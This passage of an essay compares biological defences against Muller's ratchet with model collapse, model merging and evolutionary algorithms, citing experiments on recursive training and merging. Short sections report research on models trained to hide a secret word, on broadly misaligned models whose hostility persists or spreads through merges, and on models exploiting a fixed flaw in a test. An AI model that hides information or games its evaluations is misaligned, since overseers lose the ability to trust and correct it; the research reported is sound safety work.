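The models in each group started as identical copies of either OPT-125m or GPT-2. Hodel and West split 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text at random into equal parts, one for each model, and fine-tuned each model on its part. Each model then wrote continuations of passages from its part. The researchers pooled the continuations, shuffled them and divided them equally among the models as training data for the next round. Over ten rounds, they measured the models' average perplexity on a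 fixed set of human-written Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first, because it had learned from all the real text. It then deteriorated quickly, while the group of sixteen started badly and improved. To compare the groups over time, Hodel and West averaged perplexity over all the rounds so far. By this measure, the single model was best for up to three rounds with OPT-125m and two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, a group of four was best for both. When they extended the OPT-125m runs to twenty rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

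With models almost three times as large, a single model collapsed more sharply, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen, the largest number tested. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the differences between groups, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds in much the same way.

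### Is it the number of models or the exchange between them?

Hodel and West conclude that diversity across models protects against collapse. But their sixteen models are closer to one interbreeding population than to sixteen separate lines, because every model learns from all the others' output in every round. Splitting a fixed amount of data also gives each model less to train on, and training less on bad data may be enough to reduce the harm.

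Hodel and West accept part of the second explanation. They argue that once the generated text is worse than what a model already knows, a smaller training set limits the damage. They also argue that a model learns little from its own output but may learn something useful from the output of a model trained on different text.

They ran additional experiments to separate these effects. When a single model trained on its own output, changing the size of the training set made little difference to its decline, so size alone does not explain the results. Using two identical models that both started with the full data did not prevent collapse. Two models trained on different halves of the data did better than two trained on the same half. All four had equally large training sets, so this supports the argument that differences between models matter, though the better pair also had twice as much distinct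 human text between them. Pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 also worked better than pairing two copies of either model.

Overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, also contributed. OPT-125m deteriorated about as much when Hodel and West retrained it repeatedly on the same real text. They argue that overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on real text fitted its training data more closely than the one trained on model output but declined no faster.

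The test with one model and different amounts of data is also their closest test of an isolated line. If a model with a small share of the data declines about as fast on its own output as a model with all of it, then sixteen models that exchanged nothing would probably decline like the single model. On this evidence, the benefit comes from exchange between different models, so separate lines would not get it.

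Suppose a developer has 200 examples per generation and either gives them all to one model or divides them among four models, pooling and reshuffling their output each time. With four models, two examples come from the same model only a quarter of the time, but when they do, they are four times as likely to share a parent. These effects cancel in the drift formula, so splitting should do almost nothing to slow the loss from drift. The benefit that Hodel and West found must therefore come mainly from how networks learn. This fits their method, in which the models produced their most probable continuations instead of sampling at random.

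Four isolated lines behave differently:

| Arrangement | Left within one model | Left across all the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One line, 200 examples | 8% | 8% |
| Four models, 50 examples each, pooled every generation | 8% | 8% |
| Four isolated lines, 50 examples each | 0.004% | 75% |
| Four isolated lines, 200 examples each | 8% | 77% |

*Share of the original diversity left after 500 generations of drift.*

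The 75% means only that two models chosen at random usually produce different things. Each of the four has almost certainly been reduced to a single item, so together they hold at most about four of the original thousand. Isolation preserves differences between lines while each line deteriorates, and those differences are useful only if someone can recombine them.

### When models that share data decline together

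Models that train on each other's output can also spread a decline through the whole group. Vu and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that such models can pick up concepts missing from their own training data but may also become more alike.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, studied eight different models from six organisations. In each generation, all eight wrote text for a shared pool, and the researchers then retrained each model on that pool, starting again from its original weights. Over five generations, the models' use of common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. None of the models started repeating itself, but despite their different designs, all eight changed in nearly the same direction. By the main measure of text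 similarity, they had moved about seven times as far from their starting points as they ever were from one another.

A more even mix of sources did not slow the change either. When one model, Phi-2, wrote 90% of the pool, the group changed more slowly than when all eight contributed equally, ending about two and a half generations behind. Which model wrote the most also mattered, since giving half the pool to either of two other models slowed the change less or not at all. Human text also slowed the change, putting the models 0.7 generations behind an otherwise similar group when it filled a quarter of the pool and 1.7 behind when it filled half. Each figure comes from a single run.

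Whether such a group eventually collapses depends on where its data come from. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat the models as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one learns from another's output. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit compared with the error it would have had after training on the same amount of real data. They prove that any group of models collapses if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source. The proof covers linear regression and, when samples are very large, a broader class of statistical models. Real data count as a stable source, and so does a model that was trained on real data and then frozen.

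The number of models makes no difference to this result. Three models that learn only from one another collapse, just as one model learning from itself does. Any model that keeps learning from them also collapses, even if most of its data are real. In another example, four models avoid collapse because they all learn, directly or indirectly, from a fifth, frozen model. If the frozen model starts learning from one of its students, all five collapse.

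These results concern the very long run and don't show how many generations the collapse would take. But they give a developer with several lines a reason to keep one original model frozen and to check that no line takes data from a group cut off from real data.

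## Model merging as recombination

Lines of AI can exchange weights as well as training data. In model merging, a developer combines the weights of several trained models into a single model, which takes little computing and doesn't require the original data. Recombination is the best-known natural defence against Muller's ratchet, so merging seems like the obvious way to give AI lines the same protection.

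### How sex rebuilds an undamaged genotype

Suppose the ratchet has clicked once, and two parents carry one harmful mutation each, in different genes. Their offspring inherit each gene from either parent with equal chance. A quarter of the offspring carry neither mutation, half carry one, and a quarter carry both. The offspring still carry one mutation on average, so mating alone removes no damage. But it recreates the mutation-free class that the population had lost, and selection can then favour it.

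Recombination becomes less likely to produce mutation-free offspring as mutations build up. If each parent carries five mutations, all in different genes, only one offspring in 1,024 inherits none of the ten. Recombination therefore has to happen regularly, before the parents accumulate many mutations.

Recombination can stop the ratchet even when the donated DNA is poor. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* (Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin, 2013) simulated bacteria that take up DNA from dead cells. The dead cells carried more mutations than the living ones, so the average transfer was harmful. The transfers still stopped the ratchet once they produced about one new member of the least damaged class per generation, because they then restored that class whenever it died out. About one transfer per hundred cells per generation was enough in populations of 100,000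 or more with a slow ratchet, while smaller populations needed more.

Transfers could not undo a mutation that every cell already carried. DNA from before the mutation spread would help, but it would have to survive for more than about a thousand generations, which Takeuchi and colleagues consider unrealistic in nature. A weight file from before an error spread can be stored for as long as needed.

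They also split the population into sixteen groups. Without DNA transfer, more isolated groups accumulated mutations faster. When the ratchet was fast and DNA was transferred often through a shared pool, nearly isolated groups did better than one well-mixed population of the same total size. Each group loses different genes, so a healthy copy of a gene usually survives in at least one group and spreads to the others through the pool. This is the best biological argument for keeping many lines, but it depends on the lines exchanging material often.

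Recombination also has a limit that more exchange may not overcome. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* describes simulations of gut bacteria in which very mild harmful mutations were very common. Recombination reversed a mutation 500 times as often as back mutation did, yet a population of a billion still lost fitness. The repaired versions had too small an advantage to spread before new harmful mutations arose.

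### Averaging, interference-aware merging and routing

Developers usually merge models that they have fine-tuned from the same base. The simplest method, weight averaging, takes the changes that each model has made to the base and adds their average:

merged model = base + (changes in A + changes in B) / 2

Interference-aware methods are designed to keep the parents' changes from cancelling out. The best known, TIES, discards the smallest changes. Where the parents' changes move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. Routing keeps each specialist's weights separate and sends each question to the specialist trained for it.

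Sexual reproduction can remove a fault from some offspring, because they inherit each gene whole from one parent. An averaged model inherits half of everything from each parent, so if the parents have different faults, it has both at half strength.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the size of a fault. If harm is proportional to size, two half-strength faults are as bad as one full-strength fault, and merging gains nothing. If harm grows with the square of the size, as it roughly does for small disturbances to a well-trained network, each half-strength fault does a quarter of the harm, so the two together do half the harm of one full-strength fault. Averaging N lines with unrelated faults would then reduce the harm to 1/N of a single line's. A fault that all the lines share would stay at full strength.

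Useful changes shrink in the same way. Gilestro compares this with an objection to Darwin usually credited to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, who reviewed *On the Origin of Species* in 1867. If offspring were a blend of their parents, a rare advantage would halve at every cross with a partner that lacked it. After five crosses, only 3% would remain, and selection would have almost no effect. This doesn't happen with genes because offspring inherit each one whole or not at all.

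Extra parents barely help under blending, as a small calculation shows. Suppose one of four models produces a rare item once in 1,000 examples, the other three never produce it, and a successor learns from 100 examples. If all the examples come from one parent chosen at random, the successor has about a 2.4% chance of seeing the item. If they come from an even blend of the four, the chance is about 2.5%, because the blend always includes the parent that produces the item but cuts the item's frequency to a quarter. To do better, a developer would have to keep each item at the frequency it has in the parent that produces it most often, which requires a way of telling which parent is right. The calculation concerns blended outputs and applies to averaged weights only by analogy, but averaging weights also shrinks a change found in one of N parents to 1/N of its size.

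### When merged specialists beat their parents

Recombination also has a benefit that does not depend on repair. Without recombination, useful mutations that arise in different lineages compete, and the population eventually loses some of them. *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* describes the theory, known as the Fisher-Muller effect, that sex is advantageous because it brings such mutations together in one descendant.

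Gilestro's experiments show this kind of pooling in language models. Three specialists were trained from the same Qwen2.5 base, on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each specialist's skill was in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. With a base of 0.5 billion parameters, the merged model answered 65% of the questions correctly, and the best specialist answered 59%. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 87% and 81%. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. An unrelated model, SmolLM2, gave a similar result, with 66% for the merged model and 61% for the best specialist.

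The dilution was visible on harder tasks. With 7-billion-parameter models, averaging scored 41%, the same as the best specialist, while routing scored 50%. With SmolLM2, averaging scored 17% and routing 33%, and the averaged model scored below the best specialist in every run. Gilestro concludes that routing helps most when averaging falls far short of what the specialists could achieve together. But these tests always sent each question to the specialist it belonged to, and a developer with several general-purpose lines often would not know which line to choose.

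A developer can also make several merges with different proportions and keep the best. On the hard tasks, this method beat a fixed blend in every run, including one in which the fixed blend failed badly. It makes merging more like sexual reproduction, because selection can act on different offspring, but it relies on a sound evaluator.

Some skills cannot come from merging. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity could extract a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. An adapter trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Adapters trained on either task alone succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of the two at most 12.6%. Joint training had changed the weights in directions that no weighted combination of the two single-task adapters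 could reach.

### Six generations of merging

These experiments merged models once, but a cure for the ratchet has to work generation after generation. Gilestro therefore followed three lines of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. In each generation, every line trained on 300 examples of a new skill and, to prevent forgetting, 150 examples of its earlier skills. The lines all learned the same six skills, in different orders. Gilestro ran each merging rule three times.

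| Merging rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
| --- | --- |
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge with another line in every generation | 0.27 |
| *One model taught all six skills, for comparison* | 0.80 |

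Lines that were forced to merge with others kept pace for three generations, but then their score fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Even on the skills they had been taught, they scored only 0.24, compared with about 0.78 for lines that could refuse a merge or never merged.

Optional merging avoided the collapse because the lines could keep the unchanged parent. It gave them an early lead, 0.68 against 0.60, which later disappeared. By the last generation, every line kept its unchanged parent instead of the merged model. *Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex* examines why a similar pattern occurs in biology, where recombination speeds up adaptation for a time and then stops helping when the effect of one mutation depends on others.

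Merging with an ancestor was much better than merging with another line. Gilestro correctly counts it among the policies that avoided collapse, but it was still 14 percentage points worse than not merging. The ancestor lacks the line's three most recent skills, so averaging with it probably weakens them.

Gilestro also tried selection between lines, replacing the worst line with a copy of the best after every generation. This raised the average early on but hardly changed the final scores, which were 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging. In the end, three lines did no better than one model taught every skill. The design made this outcome likely, since every line was certain to learn every skill. Merging might have raised the final scores if some skills had been available to only one line.

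### Why some models cannot merge

The distance between two models' weights is a poor guide to how well they will merge, partly because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. A network's internal units can be renumbered without changing its output, much as the rows of a spreadsheet can be reordered without changing the totals. Averaging two differently numbered networks mixes unrelated units and gives nonsense, but the average can work if a program first matches the corresponding units.

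Gilestro used small image classifiers to separate this problem from real incompatibility. When two networks had learned the same task from different random starting points, matching the units reduced the extra error of their average from 0.04 to 0.001. When the networks had learned contradictory labels for the same images, the extra error stayed at about 0.50 even after matching. As the share of contradictory labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%.

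The cause is conflicting conventions. If one model has learned to answer a two-way choice with "yes" or "no" and another with "1" or "2", the merged model cannot satisfy both. Gilestro trained two specialist language models to sort lists in opposite directions when the question didn't specify one. At full conflict, the merged models scored between 2% and 16% on these questions in the three runs, while each parent scored 23–25%. By contrast, specialists trained on unrelated tasks merged better after longer training, with merged accuracy on the parents' own tasks rising from 76% to 95% as training increased from one pass through the data to twelve.

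However, conflict does not fully explain the six-generation collapse. When Gilestro held back the two skills with conflicting answer formats until the last two generations, compulsory merging still failed from the fourth generation on. The cause may be the age of the adapters or the number of skills in them, which always rose together in these experiments.

A developer can look for conflict before merging by asking both parents the same questions. Across 39 pairs of specialists, those that disagreed more often tended to have a larger loss after merging, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.40 when Gilestro predicted losses for kinds of pairs left out of the calculation. A correlation of this size is useful as a warning but too weak to replace testing the merged model.

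The similarity of the parents' weight changes did not reliably predict how well they merged. It initially looked like a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, but parents trained on the same questions have similar changes and also merge worse. When Gilestro added pairs that shared questions without contradicting each other, the correlation fell to 0.03.

This makes it difficult for separate lines both to check and to repair one another. Disagreement between lines lets a developer notice that one has gone wrong, but lines that have developed different answers to the same questions are hard to merge. Merging works best when the lines have learned different things but give the same answers wherever their knowledge overlaps, and lines left separate for long enough may lose that agreement.

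### Removing the evaluator, recombination or diversity

Gilestro used a simulation to test whether recombination can replace the other defences. Sixty agents, each with twelve genes, evolved for 80 generations. The value of one gene depended on others, so the population could get stuck on a combination that was good but not the best. The full system scored agents partly against the true answer, bred several offspring and kept the best, and protected unusual agents from early elimination. It came close to the best possible combination.

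When Gilestro removed recombination, the population got stuck on inferior combinations. Without protection for diversity, it settled too early on a worse answer. Without outside evaluation, agents scored well by agreeing with one another, and the population converged on a confident but wrong consensus.

Gilestro admits that the last result follows from the design, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The other two results are more informative, though their size depends on settings that Gilestro did not vary. In this simulation, neither recombination nor diversity could replace a check against the truth. AI lines that grade one another could therefore exchange weights freely and still all become more wrong.

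### Populations of merged models grow alike

People who share models online have been merging them repeatedly for years, and some of the results have topped public leaderboards. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the ancestry of one successful model. Merging improved its ancestors quickly at first, then stopped helping as the models became more similar. The paper compares this to inbreeding.

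In their own experiment, they started with three models and repeatedly merged the best ones. The average score on three tests rose from 66.28 for the best starting model to 68.72 in the second generation, then stalled. By that point, the similarity between the parents' weight changes had risen from near zero to above 0.9. Choosing a less closely related partner raised the score to 69.06. That 0.34-point gain is small enough to be noise, so there is stronger evidence for the slowdown than for the benefit of choosing a less related partner.

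Later methods try to preserve variety from the start. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) makes models compete for limited resources, so that one with an unusual strength can survive despite a lower overall score. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) keeps a large archive of models for the same reason. Both methods are designed to improve performance, and a developer can't tell from a higher score on the chosen tests whether the merged models have lost something that nobody tested.

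### Repair from a stored ancestor

Better evidence of repair comes from merging within a single line. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained models on their own solutions to mathematics problems, after discarding solutions with wrong final answers. The models improved on the kind of problem they practised but often got worse on other mathematics tests. By the first or second of three rounds, even their performance on the practised kind had started to fall. Mixing in or accumulating data from earlier rounds did not prevent this.

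Yuan and colleagues then averaged the model with the original base after every round, with equal weight. They also randomly dropped some of the new changes and enlarged the rest to compensate. This prevented the collapse in all three models they tested. On the unfamiliar tests, each merge generally restored the lost performance and sometimes raised it above the original level.

This may be because averaging with the base limits how far the weights can move. If each round of training shifts them by the same amount d, ten rounds without merging shift them by 10d. Averaging with the base after every round halves the accumulated shift, so the total after each merge is d/2, then 3d/4, then 7d/8, and never exceeds d. Each merge also halves old faults, unless new training recreates them, but it halves old improvements too. This may partly explain why merging with an ancestor held back Gilestro's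 lines, which had new skills to keep.

Such merging can also reduce accuracy. In a related test, Yuan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a stronger model's answers. The training lowered its accuracy on one set of word problems from 90.0% to 72.8%, and merging the trained model with the original lowered it further, to 24.5%. On another unfamiliar test, the same merge raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.5%. A developer therefore has to test each merged model and keep the unmerged one as a fallback.

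### Does merging remove unsafe behaviour or spread it?

Merging a model with its ancestor can also restore the ancestor's weaknesses. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers merged two instruction-trained models with their base models. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. Merging with a stored version can therefore weaken safety training that a developer added after that version.

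The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite use, in which merging reverses safety losses from fine-tuning. So the effect depends on which parent has the fault.

Zhou and Rodolà measured this directly, using models that had learned to give bad medical or financial advice and, as a side effect, had become hostile or otherwise misaligned on unrelated questions. When they merged a medical model with a financial one, the merged model kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment its parents shared. When they merged a misaligned model with a harmless one in equal parts, only about 1% remained.

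This matches recombination in biology, where a second parent helps only with faults that it does not share with the first.

Merging removed less of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment. In one series of merges, when the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who checked only general behaviour might conclude that merging had fixed the model. TIES removed more of both faults than plain averaging did, but a method that removes more of one parent's changes may also remove more of that parent's useful skills.

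The proportions in a merge can also be misleading, because the parent with larger weight changes tends to dominate unless the changes are scaled. Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless adapter so that its changes were as large as those of the misaligned one. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges between a model trained to refuse requests and a model trained for classification. The refusal training had made changes four to five times as large, and the merged models learned to refuse but lost most of their ability to classify. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that one misaligned parent can compromise the safety of a merge with aligned models. A fault with large weight changes could therefore spread through a population of merging lines, even if the other parents were sound.

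### Has merging repaired accumulated damage?

The closest result to sexual repair comes from Gilestro's image classifiers, where combining two damaged networks produced a nearly undamaged one. Both networks started from the same trained base, then each specialised in different classes of image and forgot the other's. Each scored about 50% alone. Averaging them produced a network that scored 95.5%, even after the two had trained separately for 6.4 times as long as the base had.

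But the experimenter had arranged the damage so that each parent kept exactly what the other lacked. The damage came from specialising in different subjects, and neither network had accumulated a long series of small faults. In real lines, both parents may have lost the same rare skill, or a fault may be hard to separate from a useful change. The forgotten classes could probably have been recovered just as well from the stored base.

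The six-generation experiment had several generations of inheritance but little damage to repair. Because every line kept training on its old skills, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88 in the lines that could avoid merging. The main source of damage was compulsory merging. Yuan and colleagues merged after every round, so damage could not build up over several rounds without a merge. They also merged with an intact ancestor, which a developer can keep without running a second line.

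None of these experiments shows that merging independently damaged lines stops a decline that would otherwise continue. To test that, researchers would have to let several lines accumulate different faults over many generations, with no intact ancestor to draw on, and compare lines that merged with lines that did not. They would also need to test skills and behaviour that they had not used to choose the merges, since an evaluator that misses a fault in the parents will probably miss it in their offspring.

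## Evolutionary computation: when a population beats a single line

Nobody has yet run the merging experiment that would settle the question, but computer scientists have long studied lines of descent in a simpler setting, evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good solution to a problem by copying a candidate solution, changing the copies at random, scoring them and continuing from the best. The candidate is usually a string of zeros and ones, which serves as its genome, and its score serves as its fitness. This setting is simple enough for mathematicians to prove how long the search takes.

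The standard test problem is OneMax, in which the score is the number of ones in the string. A random string of 100 bits has about 50 ones, and the search ends when all 100 bits are ones. The problem is trivial, but it shows clearly whether an algorithm can keep its gains.

An elitist algorithm replaces the parent only with an offspring that scores at least as well. A non-elitist algorithm discards the parent in every generation and continues from the best offspring, even if all of them score worse than the parent. This difference often affects the build-up of errors more than the number of lines does.

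### Keeping the parent

With exact scoring, an elitist line's score never falls, so the line never loses its best class and has no ratchet. This is true even of a single line with one offspring per generation. On OneMax with 500 bits and an average of one change per copy, such a line needs fewer than 10,000 offspring on average to find the perfect string.

The guarantee covers only what the score measures. Suppose 400 bits count towards the score and another 100 don't. The algorithm accepts any change to those 100 as long as the score does not fall, so over time they become random. Similarly, if an AI line had a perfect coding test but no truthfulness test, the guarantee would cover its coding ability but not its truthfulness.

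### Discarding the parent

An algorithm that discards the parent can keep its gains only by copying them to its offspring. If a string has n bits and each flips with probability 1/n, a copy contains one change on average and is exact with probability (1 − 1/n)<sup>n</sup>, or about 0.37. With λ offspring, the probability that none is exact is about 0.63<sup>λ</sup>.

| Offspring per generation | Chance that none is an exact copy | Average wait until this happens |
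| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 generations |
| 5 | 0.10 | 10 generations |
| 10 | 0.01 | 98 generations |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 9,600 generations |
| 30 | 0.000001 | 950,000 generations |

If the parent is already perfect, losing every exact copy is a setback. Earlier in the search, a changed offspring may be as good as its parent or better, so setbacks happen somewhat less often than the table shows.

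Whether the offspring belong to one line or several matters a great deal. A single line that starts with a perfect string and produces five offspring per generation still has the string after five generations with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. If the five offspring are instead split among five separate lines, one each, a line that loses the string cannot get it back from another, and the chance that any of the five still has it after five generations is about 3%.

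In 2014 Jonathan Rowe and Dirk Sudholt proved that OneMax has a sharp threshold for the number of offspring, at about 2.2 times the natural logarithm of n, the length of the bit string (restated in Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt, 2023, *Self-adjusting Population Sizes for Non-elitist Evolutionary Algorithms*). The search is efficient at or above the threshold, but the search time grows exponentially with n when the number of offspring is clearly below it. The threshold is about 10 offspring for 100 bits and about 30 for a million. Near the end of the search, an offspring corrects the last wrong bit with a probability of only about 0.37/n, so setbacks must also become rare or they cancel the gains.

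Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt studied an algorithm that makes more offspring after a generation without improvement and fewer after a success. A popular version keeps the number steady when one generation in five succeeds. In their experiments, this version was inefficient on OneMax, but versions that increased the number more sharply after a failure worked well. Early successes come easily, so the popular version soon makes only a few offspring per generation, keeps losing progress and never reaches the harder part of the problem. A developer who discarded old versions and tested few candidates while progress was easy would run a similar risk.

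Per Kristian Lehre's 2010 theorem covers populations with many parents. It depends on the reproduction rate, the average number of offspring an individual has per generation. With an average of one change per copy, about 37% of copies are exact, so the critical rate is about 2.7, enough to produce one exact copy on average. If selection gives even the best individuals a rate clearly below this, the time needed to reach a single best string grows exponentially with its length. This is essentially Eigen's error threshold, and a larger population does not remove it.

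*Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (Doerr, 2020) strengthened the theorem to give concrete numbers. In one example, the string has 500 bits, and the algorithm makes twice as many offspring as it has parents, then keeps the better half as the next parents. The search needs more than 13 million scored offspring on average, no matter how many parents there are. The single elitist line needed fewer than 10,000 on OneMax. Under the theorem, such a population may still hold steady at a middling score rather than lose everything.

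Ochoa (2006) looked for these limits experimentally in *Error thresholds in genetic algorithms*. Genetic algorithms are evolutionary algorithms that usually also recombine pairs of parents. Ochoa started most runs with a random population and a high mutation rate, then lowered the rate in small steps, letting the population settle for thousands of generations at each step. For each important bit, most of the population had the same value below the threshold and that value lasted, while above the threshold the majority value kept changing.

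Stronger selection raised the threshold considerably, while longer strings lowered the error rate per bit that a population could tolerate. Larger populations also raised the threshold, but mainly below about 50 members, and populations of 50 and 100 had nearly the same threshold. On two practical problems with populations of 100, Ochoa found thresholds of 1.0–1.2 changes per copy for choosing which objects to pack and about 1.5 for designing an aircraft wing. Recombination did not clearly raise the threshold on either problem, and it slightly lowered the threshold on some artificial problems. Each plot shows a single run, so small differences mean little.

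Six bits in the wing problem became random even at low mutation rates because they encoded fine details of panel thickness that did not affect the score. Neither a larger population nor elitism would have preserved them.

### When the scores are noisy

Elitism depends on comparing parent and offspring correctly. If scores contain random error, a worse offspring can replace its parent, as in the earlier example of a noisy test. A parent can also receive a lucky score that better offspring fail to match.

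Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, review how much noise a single line can tolerate on OneMax. In one common model, the evaluator sometimes reads the string with one random bit flipped. For a string of n bits, a line that rescores its parent in each generation stays efficient only if the share of faulty readings is at most on the order of log(n)/n, or roughly one in 20 for 100 bits. With more noise, the search time grows faster than any fixed power of n. As the string nears perfection, improvements become rarer while the risk of replacing a good parent by mistake does not fall.

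Benchmark scores usually have a different kind of error, closer to a bell curve. On OneMax with 100 bits, a single line is provably about as fast as it would be without noise if the noise has a standard deviation below roughly a quarter of the value of one bit. With a standard deviation equal to the value of one bit, the search time becomes exponential. In the earlier example of an AI line that lost 0.2 points per version, the standard error of each score was about six times that loss.

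Gießen and Kötzing, in *Robustness of Populations in Stochastic Environments* (2016), proved that a population whose size grows only with the logarithm of the string length n can handle far more noise than a single line can. The survey *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) gives sufficient population sizes for OneMax. If half of all readings have one bit flipped and the string has 100 bits, about 175 competing parents are enough. With only one parent, the number of offspring per generation that the same theorems show to be sufficient is about 11,000, although smaller numbers may also work.

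Antipov and colleagues showed that the number of offspring can be much smaller. In their model, noise can flip any number of bits. They proved that if the number of offspring is a large enough multiple of log(n), noise slows the search by at most a constant factor, even when a fixed share of all readings is faulty. Their proof uses the fact that part of any apparent gain is real. If mutation and noise flip bits at the same rate, about half of the apparent gain is real on average, so choosing the best-looking offspring still improves the line.

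In experiments with heavy noise, Antipov and colleagues used more offspring per generation for longer strings, from about 58 for 64 bits to about 136 for 16,384 bits. The algorithm worked equally well whether it kept or discarded the parent, because with so many offspring at least one is almost certain to be an exact copy of the parent. At a hundredth of that noise level, even four offspring per generation were clearly better than one on a 64-bit string.

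These results support having many candidates, but the candidates have to compete. In the experiments of Antipov and colleagues, all the offspring belonged to one line, and the many parents that Gießen and Kötzing studied belonged to one population in which the lowest scorer dropped out. Five isolated lines with one offspring each would all have the same difficulty with noise as a single line. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) also describes a limit to how many candidates are worth having, a cut-off beyond which the total work increases significantly.

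A developer can instead score each candidate several times. Averaging these scores can make a single line robust to noise, but Antipov and colleagues note that for candidates of n bits, the proofs often require more than n<sup>3</sup> measurements, or a million for 100 bits. If the noise is not too strong, using the median can reduce this to the order of log(n) measurements. Occasional wild errors distort an average but barely affect a median if most readings are right. The median has no such advantage when the errors follow a bell curve.

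Rescoring can also make matters worse. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied the LeadingOnes problem, in which the score is the number of ones before the first zero. A string with 60 leading ones scores only 2 if noise flips its third bit. If an algorithm rescores the parent in every generation, this can happen each time, and many much worse offspring can then replace the parent. With rescoring, a single line working on 100 bits can tolerate only about one faulty reading in 2,000 scorings, to within a constant factor.

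When the algorithm scored each parent only once and kept that score, a single line remained efficient even with frequent scoring errors. For 100 bits, with one bit misread in half of all scorings, Antipov and Doerr's theorem gives an upper bound of about 60,000 generations for the average search, compared with 10,000 without noise. A falsely high score holds the line back only until an offspring matches it. In their experiments, the line that never rescored its parent performed much as it did without noise, even at high noise rates.

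Rescoring did damage because the algorithm deleted a good parent after one bad reading. A developer can keep a stored AI model and repeat the test before deciding whether to delete it, so this result does not count against retesting stored models. The effect of rescoring also depends on the algorithm. Antipov and Doerr cite an algorithm modelled on ant colonies that essentially cannot find shortest paths under noise unless it rescores its solutions.

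Retesting doesn't help when the evaluator makes the same error every time. Theorists model this as frozen noise, in which each possible string receives a fixed error before the search begins. Antipov and colleagues report that elitist algorithms with one parent are inefficient on such problems, however many offspring they make, because an overrated string can block better ones indefinitely. An algorithm that discards its parent can escape that string. A developer who always keeps the top scorer could likewise get stuck with a model that exploits a fixed flaw in the test.

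### Escaping from a local peak

A line that never gets worse can still stop improving. It may reach a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though a much better solution exists further away. Keeping several lines can help here, for reasons that have little to do with accumulated errors.

The usual example is a problem called Jump, which scores a string of bits. The score rises with the number of ones until only a few zeros are left, then drops sharply, and is high again only when every bit is a one. Suppose the string has 100 bits and the score drops once fewer than four zeros remain. An elitist line easily reaches 96 ones, but to improve further, a single offspring has to change all four remaining zeros and no other bits. The chance is about one in 260 million.

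Recombination, usually called crossover in these algorithms, can make the jump far easier. The offspring takes each bit at random from one of two parents, and mutation then acts as before. If both parents have 96 ones but their zeros are in different places, each has the ones the other lacks.

| Zeros in the same place in both parents | Chance that an offspring is perfect |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 650 |
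| 1 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 410,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 260 million |

Each shared zero makes success about 25 times less likely, and crossover between identical parents is useless. Populations easily become identical through premature convergence, in which the descendants of one early success take over before the search finds anything better. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved in 2002 that crossover can speed up the search on Jump. In 2018 Duc-Cuong Dang and colleagues proved that crossover followed by mutation can also create some of the variety that crossover needs. With ordinary mutation rates and a suitable population size, their algorithm was faster than a single line by a factor on the order of n/log(n).

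Separate lines can help even without crossover. Suppose a problem has two peaks, one slightly higher than the other, and a random starting point is equally likely to lead to either. The chance that five isolated elitist lines all miss the higher peak is 1/32. Tobias Friedrich and colleagues proved in 2009 that a single mixed population can do much worse on such a problem. Unless the population is very large, the descendants on one peak displace those on the other, and the population misses the higher peak about half the time.

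Isolation alone is not enough when a search meets many such choices in a row. Island models divide a population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Ten islands might each face ten forks, with a 50% chance of reaching a dead end at each fork. If the islands never exchange members, the chance that any of them passes all ten forks is about 1%. If a successful island sends copies to the others after every fork, the population fails only when all ten islands go wrong at the same fork, so it passes all ten forks about 99% of the time.

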